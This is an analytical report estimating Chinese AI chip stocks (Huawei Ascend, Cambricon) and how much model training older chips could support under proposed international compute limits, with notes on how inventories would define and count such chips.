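A 910B package holds a compute die and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the die with data. Its successor, the 910C, has two compute dies and twice the memory. To build either, Huawei needs working dies, enough memory and a factory that can join them without damaging them.

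SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and many of its dies have defects. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimates that a SMIC wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910B, according to a summary on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki. A source told CSIS that only about 16 of the 80 work fully. Some of the others work at reduced speed. Few customers want these, but a covert project might accept them. If Huawei kept those dies and had spare memory, it could build slow chips that never appeared in sales figures.

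*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Even at 16 good dies per wafer, a tenth of that capacity would yield 72,000 good dies a month.

Memory is harder to get. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung in South Korea. The United States announced limits on these sales on December 2, 2024, but did not require full compliance until December 31. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks between those dates. Two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly kept supplying some memory after the deadline by shipping it on non-functional chips.

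A 910B with 64 gigabytes needs four 16-gigabyte stacks and a 910C needs eight, so the 13 million stacks would be enough for about 3.2 million 910Bs or 1.6 million 910Cs. China's main memory maker, CXMT, had barely begun to produce HBM in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

Packaging causes further losses. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survive it, so about one attempt in four may waste two dies and eight memory stacks.

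### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei used dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. In 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a 910B, a chip Huawei launched two years after TSMC was supposed to have stopped supplying Huawei. Taipei Times (2024) reported that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo is affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines.

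TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and told the US government. Prothom Alo's *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor* reports that Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China AI-capable chips made at 7 nanometers or below. Claims Journal (2025) reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. By comparison, the hard-disk maker Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for its sales to Huawei.

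Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis puts the number at 2.9 million and calculates in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that this would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million other chips. Those numbers add up exactly if the other chips are 910Cs, which have two dies each. The two estimates are consistent, since "more than 2 million" has no upper limit.

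In a 2026 report on Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI says that Huawei used Sophgo as a shell company to buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take at least 36,000 wafers, so the price would be at most about $14,000 per wafer. That is plausible for this generation of chips, so the die count and the spending estimate are consistent. An order of that size should be easy to find in TSMC's records, but a search for only Huawei's orders would miss it because it would be under Sophgo's name.

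These dies may account for most of what people call China's domestic production. SemiAnalysis estimates that output in 2024 was about 450,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs, and it forecast 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs for 2025. Together, those chips contain about 2 million compute dies. If a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei would have needed 2.7 million dies, still fewer than the 2.9 million from TSMC.

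Huawei could in principle have built every Ascend it shipped in those two years from Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, although some of the dies came from SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to last into 2026.

### Which design TSMC copied

Sources disagree on whether the Sophgo dies follow the first Ascend 910 or the 910B. The two designs are easy to tell apart under a microscope. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compares them using photographs of the bare silicon:

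| | First Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of compute die | 456 mm² | 666 mm² |
| Cores | 32 | 25 |
| Foundry | TSMC | SMIC (believed) |

The case for the older design comes mainly from the same website, Tom's Hardware. *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* argues that CSIS misidentified the dies. It says the 910B and 910C have nothing to do with TSMC, because Huawei redesigned the chip so that SMIC could make it. It says the dies TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 were for the original 910. An earlier article, *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm suspected acting as a Huawei proxy*, likewise says that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the first 910.

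This is plausible, because Huawei already had a working design for TSMC's factories and would have had to adapt the 910B to them. But neither article gives a measurement of a die that TSMC made for Sophgo.

There is more evidence for the 910B design. Reuters's sources said the Sophgo chip matched the die in a 910B, and the officials who spoke to CSIS described the dies as 910B dies. TechInsights later opened several 910Cs and again found TSMC dies, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC responded that the die was the same one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, Notebookcheck reported.

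Epoch AI says that the 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each. That is the same size as the 910B's die and almost 50% larger than the first 910's. So if TSMC made dies for the 910C, they were almost certainly of the newer design.

Tom's Hardware says that the 910C has only one compute die, but Epoch AI, CSIS and SemiAnalysis all treat it as having two. Tom's Hardware is probably wrong, which makes its account of the Sophgo dies less convincing. TechInsights could settle the question with its measurements, but it released its analysis of the 910C only to subscribers (TechInsights, 2025).

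The answer has little effect on total computing power, since the 910B's peak of 280 to 400 TFLOP/s overlaps with the first generation's. It matters more for identifying chips, because if Tom's Hardware is right, some packages sold as 910Bs contain a first-generation die, and counting cores would not reveal when a chip was made.

### Four counts of the 910B

Epoch AI has collected estimates of Ascend shipments from the *Financial Times*, the Chinese business news site 36kr, the investment research firm Bernstein, SemiAnalysis and the US Commerce Department:

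| Chips | Units | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 910B in 2024 | 200,000 | *Financial Times* |
| 910B in 2024 | about 400,000 | 36kr |
| 910B in 2024 | 450,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| 910B in 2024 | 450,000 | Bernstein |
| All Ascends in 2025 | 200,000 | US Commerce Department |
| All Ascends in 2025 | 700,000 | Bernstein |
| All Ascends in 2025 | 805,000 | SemiAnalysis |

The 910B's most commonly quoted peak is 320 TFLOP/s, or 0.32 H100e. At that speed, the gap of 250,000 chips in 2024 is about 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI's model, which includes faster and slower versions of the chip, averages about 0.35 H100e per chip, for a gap of about 88,000 H100e. Even the smaller figure is more than nine times the upper estimate for first-generation Ascend 910s at large sites.

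The gap for 2025 is much larger, partly because a 910C is worth about 0.8 H100e. SemiAnalysis's mix of chips is worth roughly 570,000 H100e. The Commerce Department's 200,000 chips would be worth about 65,000 H100e if they were all 910Bs and 160,000 if they were all 910Cs. The two estimates differ by 400,000 to 500,000 H100e.

The two figures may cover different chips, however. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. That would exclude every Ascend with a TSMC die, and possibly those with Korean memory. Both figures could then be roughly right. Patel and colleagues call the lower one "significantly off the mark".

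The TSMC dies also make the low counts hard to believe. Making only 200,000 910Bs in 2024 and 200,000 910Cs in 2025 would have required 600,000 dies, or 800,000 with packaging losses. If Huawei had received 2 million from TSMC, at least 1.2 million would still have been in storage at the end of 2025, even if SMIC had made none. Huawei had little reason to leave them there while it had memory to go with them and Chinese companies were short of AI chips. If it did, an inventory of finished chips would not include the capacity in those unused dies.

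The best estimates therefore seem to be around 400,000 910Bs in 2024 and 800,000 Ascends in 2025, which are also Epoch AI's totals. They are less certain than the agreement between SemiAnalysis and Bernstein suggests, because Bernstein's estimate is known only from press reports and the two firms may have spoken to the same suppliers. The firms also disagree about the mix of chips in 2025. Bernstein expected 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs, which would come to about 390,000 H100e, roughly a third less than SemiAnalysis's total.

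Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Half are 950PRs, a new chip that doesn't use HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs built with foreign memory, mostly from Huawei's remaining stockpile. The 910C will therefore still be in production as it ages.

### Cambricon's published accounts

Cambricon's chips are much easier to count because the company is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and reports how many units it makes and sells. It produced 127,673 units in 2025, 409.84% more than in 2024. That implies about 25,000 units in 2024 (127,673 ÷ 5.0984), and Epoch AI assumes all of them were Siyuan 590s.

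Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025. It starts from the 117,436 units sold and subtracts about 7,200 small chips made for devices outside data centers. The number of small chips comes from dividing their revenue, 3.39 million yuan, by an estimated price of 471 yuan each.

The split is not exact, because Cambricon's production figure covers all its products. If some of the 2024 units were small chips, the company made fewer than 25,000 Siyuan 590s that year. But outside evidence supports the estimate. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024, or 80% of the estimated total. Cambricon's largest customer, which many observers believe is ByteDance, provided 79.1% of its revenue that year.

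Cambricon also made about 10,000 more units in 2025 than it sold. Some were probably on their way to customers, and others may have been in its warehouses. A count based only on sales would miss them, though the company's accounts show they exist.

The Siyuan 590's speed is less certain than the number made. Reports of its 16-bit peak range from about 280 to 345 TFLOP/s, while Epoch AI uses an 8-bit figure to rate it at 0.26 H100e. The roughly 135,000 chips from both years would therefore amount to 35,000 to 47,000 H100e, which is more than twice Frontier's capacity but a small fraction of Huawei's.

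Cambricon's earlier data-center chips, the Siyuan 290 and 370, add little. Epoch AI does not count them because it considers them a negligible share of the chips now in use.

Baidu and Hygon, two other Chinese companies with their own AI chips, are also missing from Epoch AI's dataset. Baidu said in 2021 that it had deployed more than 20,000 of its first Kunlun chips, but Samsung manufactured them and Baidu used them mainly to run finished models. In 2025, Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 P800s, a much newer Kunlun chip. Public evidence on Hygon's accelerators is too limited for a useful estimate.

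### The ministry's 1,882 exaflops

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced in 2026 that the country had 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power (an exaflop is a million TFLOP/s). The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compared this figure with the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. It cites unnamed experts who see signs of a "dark pool" of computing power far larger than China's public reports suggest.

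The Top500 and the ministry measure computing power differently, so comparing their figures does not reveal any hidden chips. The Top500 measures how fast a machine solves a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, while the ministry uses a number format designed for AI, in which the same hardware is much faster. Frontier, for example, scores about 1.35 exaflops on the Top500, but its MI250X cards have a combined 16-bit peak of 14.4 exaflops. The Star's adjusted figure for China, 120 to 230 exaflops, amounts to the ministry's total divided by between 8 and 16.

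Even that adjustment is doubtful, because many AI chips have little or no hardware for 64-bit arithmetic. The matrix units in the first Ascend 910 support only fp16 and INT8. A large cluster of such chips could train a language model and still score very poorly on the Top500 test.

Jack Dongarra, a founder of the Top500 supercomputer list, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced systems because of political tensions and US export controls. Chinese operators do keep some supercomputers off this voluntary list, but their absence doesn't show how many AI chips the country has, because companies that run commercial AI data centers, in China or elsewhere, have little reason to submit their systems.

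The same method would find a "dark pool" in the United States. The Star cites estimates that the country has 50% to 75% of the world's computing capacity. Half of Epoch AI's worldwide total of about 20 million H100e would be roughly 10,000 exaflops at 16 bits. El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the list, scores about 1.8 exaflops.

Known chips can account for much of the Chinese figure. If the ministry counts 16-bit peaks, 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 total 710,000 H100e for Huawei, and its estimates for Cambricon add about 35,000. Analysts believe that Nvidia also sold China about 1 million H20s in 2024. Nvidia designed the H20 to be slow enough to comply with export rules, and a million of them equal about 150,000 H100e.

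These three sources supply nearly half the total. Nvidia's other sales to China and the chips that arrived in 2026 would account for some of the rest. The calculation is rough because the ministry may use different number formats or include chips that only run finished models. But it leaves no obvious surplus that only secret factories or unknown imports could explain.

The ministry's figure is also unlikely to include chips that China wanted to hide, since the government chose to publish it. The total gives no chip types, serial numbers or locations, so nobody could tell from it whether China had left out a cluster.

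### Training on the 910B and its successors

Huawei's software has improved greatly since 2022, when the chips that trained CodeGeeX reached at most 12.5% of their peak performance. The clearest evidence is Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei described in April 2025. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips and reported more than 50% utilization. Each chip had 64 gigabytes of memory, which is consistent with the 910B.

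By the usual formula, the run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times the MIRI draft's limit for new models. At 50% of 320 TFLOP/s, the cluster would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP after nine days and finished the run after about 94. That 50% utilization is slightly better than the 46% Google achieved with PaLM.

Sparse models are harder to train efficiently than dense ones, because their specialist parts, called experts, sit on different chips that must constantly exchange data. In May 2025, Huawei reported 30% utilization on about 6,000 Ascends for Pangu Ultra MoE, a sparse model with 718 billion parameters, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup with about 4,000. Teams training dense models on Frontier's MI250X cards achieved roughly 30% too.

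Both results come from Huawei, which sells the chips, wrote the software and could assign its best engineers to the work. Other companies have had mixed experiences. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's chips delayed training of the next model from DeepSeek, one of China's most capable AI companies, and DeepSeek still ran its existing models mostly on Western hardware. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

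There has been some success outside Huawei since then. In January 2026, Zhipu AI, one of the developers of CodeGeeX, released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, which contain 910Bs. Zhipu used MindSpore, the same framework used for CodeGeeX. GLM-Image is much smaller than the Pangu models, so this is better evidence that another company can use the chips than that it can match Huawei's results at large scale.

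Huawei has also released the source code for many parts of CANN, so an owner of 910Bs could fix more problems without Huawei's help than the CodeGeeX team could in 2022. But the newest software may gradually become harder to run on the 910B. The Ascend 950 supports a style of programming similar to CUDA's, which earlier Ascends don't support, and programs written for the 950 may need substantial changes to run on the older chips.

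## How much training these chips could support

Known stocks range from 144 MI100s in one test machine to about 600,000 Huawei 910Bs. The table lists each count with the best evidence that the chip can train a large model. A count is "measured" if owners or operators published it and "inferred" if it comes from prices, capacity figures or analysts' reports.

| Chip | Count | Basis | H100e | Utilization in long runs | Largest documented run (FLOP) | Main holders |
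|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | at least 512 | measured | 24 | – | – | Google |
| TPU v3 | at least 4,096 | measured | 509 | about 30% | 5.0 × 10²³ (Gopher) | Google |
| TPU v4 | at least 32,768 | measured | 9,107 | 46%, or 30% with stops | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | Google |
| MI100 | at least 144 | measured | 27 | – | – | laboratories, small buyers |
| MI250X, five public sites | about 52,000 | measured | 20,100 | 27–33% | 1.7 × 10²³ | governments |
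| MI250X, elsewhere | 6,000–35,000 | inferred | 2,300–13,500 | – | – | unknown |
| Gaudi 1 | at least 336 | measured | – | – | – | Amazon, a San Diego research center |
| Gaudi 2 | 10,000–40,000 sold | inferred | 4,400–17,500 | 56%, using FP8 | 8 × 10²² | clouds, private companies |
| First Ascend 910 | 6,000–33,000 at large sites | inferred | 1,600–8,600 | 3% on average, 12.5% at best | about 5 × 10²³ (PanGu-Σ, rough estimate); 6.6 × 10²² (CodeGeeX) | Chinese laboratories and cities |
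| Ascend 910B | about 600,000 made in 2024–2025 | inferred | 210,000 | 50% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ (Pangu Ultra) | Chinese companies |
| Siyuan 590 | about 135,000 | inferred | 35,000–47,000 | – | – | ByteDance, other Chinese companies |

The Gaudi 2 row excludes chips that Intel never sold. Intel wrote off another $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI, so the unsold stock may be larger than the 2024 accounts show. But Intel was mainly selling Gaudi 3 by then, so the later write-off may include few older chips.

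Only the TPU v4 and the 910B have a documented training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for new models. For the other chips, any figure above that limit is an extrapolation from smaller runs.

### Six months of training

Both calculations below assume a training run of 180 days, or 15.55 million seconds. That is almost three times as long as PaLM's training took, but a patient state could accept it.

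The first takes all of Frontier at 30% utilization, which teams have sustained on a few thousand of its cards:

37,632 cards × 383 TFLOP/s × 0.30 × 15.55 million seconds ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 400 times the largest documented run on these cards. Utilization of 30% is probably too high for all of Frontier, since it fell to 22% on 16,384 cards in the benchmark by Singh and colleagues. At 20%, Frontier would do 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A covert project would be more likely to get part of the machine than all of it. The 2,048 cards in four of Frontier's cabinets would do 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30%.

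The second calculation takes 10,000 first-generation Ascend 910s, a number toward the lower end of the inferred range, with the faster variant's peak of 320 TFLOP/s. At full speed they would do 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 180 days. At realistic speeds they would do much less:

- 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 3% utilization
- 6.0 × 10²⁴ at 12%
- 1.5 × 10²⁵ at 30%

The first two rates are roughly the average and best speeds from CodeGeeX's training. Those percentages were calculated from a peak of 256 TFLOP/s, so the totals are slightly too high. 10,000 chips would do 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the average measured speed, or 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the best. The 30% rate comes from the MI250X and is more than twice CodeGeeX's best rate.

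The hardware is the same in all three cases, and nearly all of the tenfold spread comes from software, including time lost to crashes. At 3%, a state would need 100,000 chips to match 10,000 chips at 30%, and there is no evidence that so many exist. Hiring the engineers who know the chip best would therefore help more than finding another warehouse of chips.

The chip has only one vector unit per core, which may still keep utilization below 30% no matter how good the software is. Huawei's 910B has two per core, and Huawei reported 50% utilization on what appear to be 910Bs. At that rate, ten thousand 910Bs would do 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 180 days.

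### Known models and proposed limits

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in July 2025.

| Chips, running for 180 days | Share of GPT-4's training compute | Share of Grok 4's | Multiple of a 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Frontier at 30% | 340% | 13% | 67 |
| 2,048 of Frontier's cards at 30% | 18% | 0.7% | 3.7 |
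| 10,000 first Ascend 910s at 3% | 7% | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 first Ascend 910s at 12% | 30% | 1.2% | 6 |
| 10,000 first Ascend 910s at 30% | 75% | 3% | 15 |

Frontier could have trained a leading model a few years ago. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, for about 54 days on 16,000 H100s at 38–41% utilization. That is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Frontier has almost as much peak throughput as Meta's cluster, but at 30% utilization it would need about 80 days to do the same work.

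Companies have not published the training compute of their closed 2026 frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on such models has been limited since early 2025. The newest models may have used much more compute than Grok 4, so the percentages in that column probably overstate how close these chips could come to today's frontier.

Whether a hidden run would break an agreement depends on where the agreement sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for limiting AI or verifying limits on it. Four of them give a maximum for training compute: one sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The time needed to reach each limit varies enormously:

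| Limit (FLOP) | All of Frontier at 30% | 10,000 first Ascend 910s at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.7 days | 30 days |
| 10²⁵ | 27 days | 10 months |
| 10²⁷ | 7.3 years | 83 years |

Old chips therefore threaten mainly strict agreements. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a looser one, with limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model. Frontier's peak is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, well within the second limit. A state that used Frontier for six months would break neither limit, although both proposals with a 10²⁷ maximum would require a license or monitoring for training above 10²⁵ FLOP.

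Even if a limit stopped all countries from training new models tomorrow, models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train would still exist. A state with a copy of one would gain little from spending six months training a weaker model on the Frontier supercomputer. It would gain more by training the existing model further, perhaps for a military task or to remove safeguards.

The MIRI draft's limit for further training is only 10²³ FLOP. All of Frontier would exceed it in under seven hours, and 10,000 first-generation Ascends would exceed it in 12 days even at 3% utilization. Poor software would therefore do little to prevent a state from passing this limit. *Keep the Future Human* would instead add the original model's training compute to that of any further training, so a state that started from a very large model would already have used part of its allowance.

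### A tiny share of the world's chips

Frontier's 14,600 H100e are about 0.07% of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts as sold by the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's 8-bit scale, Frontier counts as about 7,300 H100e, or 0.04%. Chipmakers sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025, equivalent on that scale to one Frontier about every six hours.

Many of the chips sold were not yet running. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. Using these lower totals barely changes Frontier's share.

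A single company or even a single data center can now have far more computing capacity than Frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 at 1.7 million H100e, more than 200 times Frontier's on the same scale. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data center reached about 300,000 H100e in June 2025. At the same 16-bit utilization, a site of that size could match Frontier's six months of work in about nine days.

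The first Ascend 910 is just as marginal within China. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* figure quoted in *Weekly*, from the newsletter chipbriefing. Ten thousand of the old chips, at 0.32 H100e each, would add about 0.3% to that total.

Without an agreement, a government that put secret effort into running old Ascends would fall behind companies that bought new chips. Rivals could train on hundreds of times more hardware, and their lead would keep growing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

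A violator's share of the world's chips matters much less if everyone else is obeying a limit on training. If all parties agreed to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and one secretly used 6.7 × 10²⁵ on Frontier, it would put 67 times as much computation into a new model as any compliant rival could, even though others held nearly all the world's chips. Those chips would affect the outcome only if their owners also broke the agreement or discovered the violation in time to respond.

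This advantage is smaller if powerful models from before the agreement are widely available, since the secret model would have to beat those as well. The state would gain a larger advantage by combining its hidden chips with an old model and with research that others have agreed not to do.

Peak speed also understates how far old chips have fallen behind at running models. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, a November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, estimates how many requests the world's chips could serve when models work as agents on long tasks with a lot of text in memory. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit peak throughput grew 2.6-fold.

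The Russian technology site iXBT explains in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the measure also reflects memory and the links between chips. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 can do the work of eight H200s, which are H100s with more memory. But in a test with a real model, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed.

Developers now often improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. The chips spend much of this training running the model, so a hidden cluster may be slower at it than its H100e suggests.

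### Experiments, breakdowns and memory

The 180-day totals assume that the chips spend all their time on one successful run. Developers also train many small models to choose a design and test their data. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says that research and experiments, rather than final training runs, took most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A covert project could save time by copying a published design, but it would still need to test which parts of its software worked on old hardware.

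Breakdowns would add to the training time. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. Frontier's cards are within that age range, while the first Ascends are at or past the end of it.

If a tenth of a cluster's chips failed each year and the owner had no spares, the cluster would lose only about 2.5% of its capacity on average over 180 days. Interruptions would slow training more, because one stalled chip can leave all the others idle.

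Suppose that a tenth of the chips fail each year and that each failure costs the run one hour, including the steps it has to repeat:

| Cluster | Failures per day | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 of Frontier's cards | 0.6 | 2% |
| 10,000 Ascend 910s | 2.7 | 11% |
| All of Frontier | 10.3 | 43% |

Both assumptions are illustrative, since owners rarely publish failure rates for chips of this age. At other rates, failures would still interrupt a run across a whole supercomputer much more often than one across a few cabinets. If engineers cut each stop to ten minutes by saving the model more often and keeping spare servers ready, the loss on Frontier would fall to about 7%.

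PaLM's training run lost about a third of its potential output to stops and repeated work, on nearly new hardware. If Frontier also lost a third, and experiments took half of the 180 days, the final run would get about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is close to GPT-4's total training compute and 22 times the strictest proposed limit.

Memory should not be a major problem. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would suit a dense model with about 350 billion parameters trained on 7 trillion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of the model needs about 5.7 terabytes. The 10,000 Ascends have 320 terabytes in total, enough to hold dozens of copies.

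Each Ascend has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model would have to be spread over at least 177 chips, compared with 71 H100s or 44 MI250X cards. These counts exclude the memory needed for the text passing through the model. Splitting the model across more chips means they have to exchange more data, which lowers utilization.

Sparse models are even harder to train, because the chips must store even the parameters that a given token does not use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and would need at least 336 Ascends per copy, again at 16 bytes per parameter. The MI250X, with 128 gigabytes of memory, suits such models better, although Frontier's slower links between servers would still limit training.

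### Training on several kinds of chip at once

A state might hold modest stocks of different chips, such as MI250X cards and Gaudi 2s, and want to combine them. The slowest chips would then limit the speed of each training step.

An MI250X doing 115 TFLOP/s of useful work (30% of its peak) could be paired with a first-generation Ascend doing 32 TFLOP/s. If both get the same amount of text, the MI250X sits idle until the Ascend finishes, and the pair does only 64 TFLOP/s, less than the MI250X would do alone. If each gets text in proportion to its speed, the pair could in theory do 147 TFLOP/s.

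Engineers can also divide the model itself unevenly, giving the slower chips fewer layers. *ETH* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for a good division. Its developers tested it with models of up to 175 billion parameters on two clusters, one with three versions of Huawei's 910B and one with a mix of Nvidia A100s and RTX 3090 gaming cards. The work is directly relevant to a stockpile of 910Bs that vary in speed, including the slower ones made from partly defective dies.

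Combining chips from different makers is harder because each maker supplies its own communication library. *HetCCL* (2026), which proposes a system for coordinating communication between them, identifies differences in how programmers control each maker's chips as a major obstacle. Adding up gradients is especially difficult because the chips have to calculate with one another's data as well as pass it on.

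In the most encouraging result, a system mixing AMD and Nvidia GPUs trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters at up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*). The team, from the company Zettabyte AI, first passed data between the two makers' GPUs through the servers' CPUs. It reached 98% with a faster method it developed later, in which the GPUs transfer data directly, without first copying it into the server's main memory.

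Chips from two different makers can train a model together with little loss, at least when the model is small. Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes only about 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as a single MI250X holds. A model split over hundreds of chips would exchange far more data, and the links between two unlike clusters could easily slow the training down.

The older TPUs use bf16 and the first Ascend uses fp16, so training on both together would require exchanging gradients in 32-bit form, which doubles the traffic, or converting them with some loss of precision. Google's TPU library is also closed, which makes it hard for outsiders to add another maker's chips.

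A state would usually gain little from solving these problems, because it could train the main model on its best cluster and use the other chips for experiments, preparing data or running the finished model. Adding up the H100e of several stocks therefore overstates the compute available for one training run.

### Better algorithms

Better data, model designs and training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach the same performance. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that pace, the compute needed falls by almost two-thirds each year.

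DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and equaled or beat the original version on many standard tests with about a seventh of the training compute. That is close to the sixth or so expected if the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months.

If the same trend continued until October 2026, matching the original GPT-4 would take only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Ten thousand first-generation Ascends could do that in two months, even at 3% utilization. This is a long extrapolation, and the true requirement could easily be several times higher. Even so, a chip's age is a poor guide to what a state could train on it unless we also consider how recent the training methods are.

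Older chips may not benefit fully from new training methods. Part of DeepSeek-V3's efficiency comes from its sparse design and from training largely in FP8. Sparse models need fast links between chips, and of the older chips only Gaudi 2 supports FP8. A team using MI250Xs or first-generation Ascends could adopt better data and most design changes, but would miss some of the efficiency gains achieved on newer hardware.

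Algorithmic progress also makes a fixed compute limit less effective. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years will achieve as much as one of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP does today, making a hidden cluster eight times as useful without new hardware. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues try to slow this progress by allowing only approved techniques in training runs above 10²² FLOP. A covert project could ignore that rule, but if open research slowed, its own staff would have to make most of the new discoveries.

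## Whether a state could keep these chips out of an agreed inventory

Old chips can be missing from an inventory because the agreement does not define them as AI chips or because their owner left them out. Negotiators can easily fix a bad definition. Inspectors need evidence to find chips that an owner left out, and the evidence on old chips is patchy.

### Which chips count

American export controls contain the best-known legal definition of an advanced AI chip. They score chips by total processing performance, which is peak TFLOP/s multiplied by bit length, in whichever number format gives the highest result. This measure brought Gaudi 2 under the rules in 2023. The main tier covers any data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip that scores at least 1,600 if its performance density (the score divided by the area of its dies in square millimeters) is 5.92 or more.

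| Chip | Score | Covered at 4,800 alone? | Covered with the density test? | Chips needed to hold 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 736 | no | no | 80 |
| TPU v3 | 1,968 | no | no | 40 |
| TPU v4 | 4,400 | no | yes | 40 |
| MI100 | 2,960 | no | no | 40 |
| MI250X | 6,128 | yes | yes | 10 |
| Gaudi 1 | no agreed peak | unclear | unclear | 40 |
| Gaudi 2 | 6,912 | yes | yes | 14 |
| First Ascend 910 | 4,096–5,120 | fastest variants only | yes | 40 |
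| Ascend 910B (64 GB) | 4,480–6,400 | faster versions only | probably | 20 |

A threshold of 4,800 alone would miss every old TPU, the MI100 and the slower Ascends. This gap is serious because Google's eight v4 pods in Oklahoma could do 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days at the speed reached in PaLM's training. The density test closes much of the gap. The v4 has a density above 7.3 because its die is smaller than 600 square millimeters, and the first Ascend 910 has a density of about 9.0, counting only its compute die. The TPU v3 and MI100 still fall outside the test because their dies are large for their speed, although a lower tier of the same rules covers the MI100.

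Lowering the threshold enough to cover the TPU v3 would also bring in gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 3090, released in 2020, has a 16-bit peak of about 142 TFLOP/s and scores 2,272, more than a TPU v3. Inspectors would have to count gaming cards in homes and shops to be sure of finding the TPUs. A list of named models would work better, because about a dozen entries would cover every older chip in the table, including the first Gaudi, whose score inspectors could not look up.

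The table's last column shows what changes if the threshold applies to whole clusters. The MIRI draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would cover clusters of even the lowest-scoring chips. A single TPU v2 pod holds more than three times that. The draft treats chips at the same site as a cluster, so a warehouse full of unplugged Gaudis would count too.

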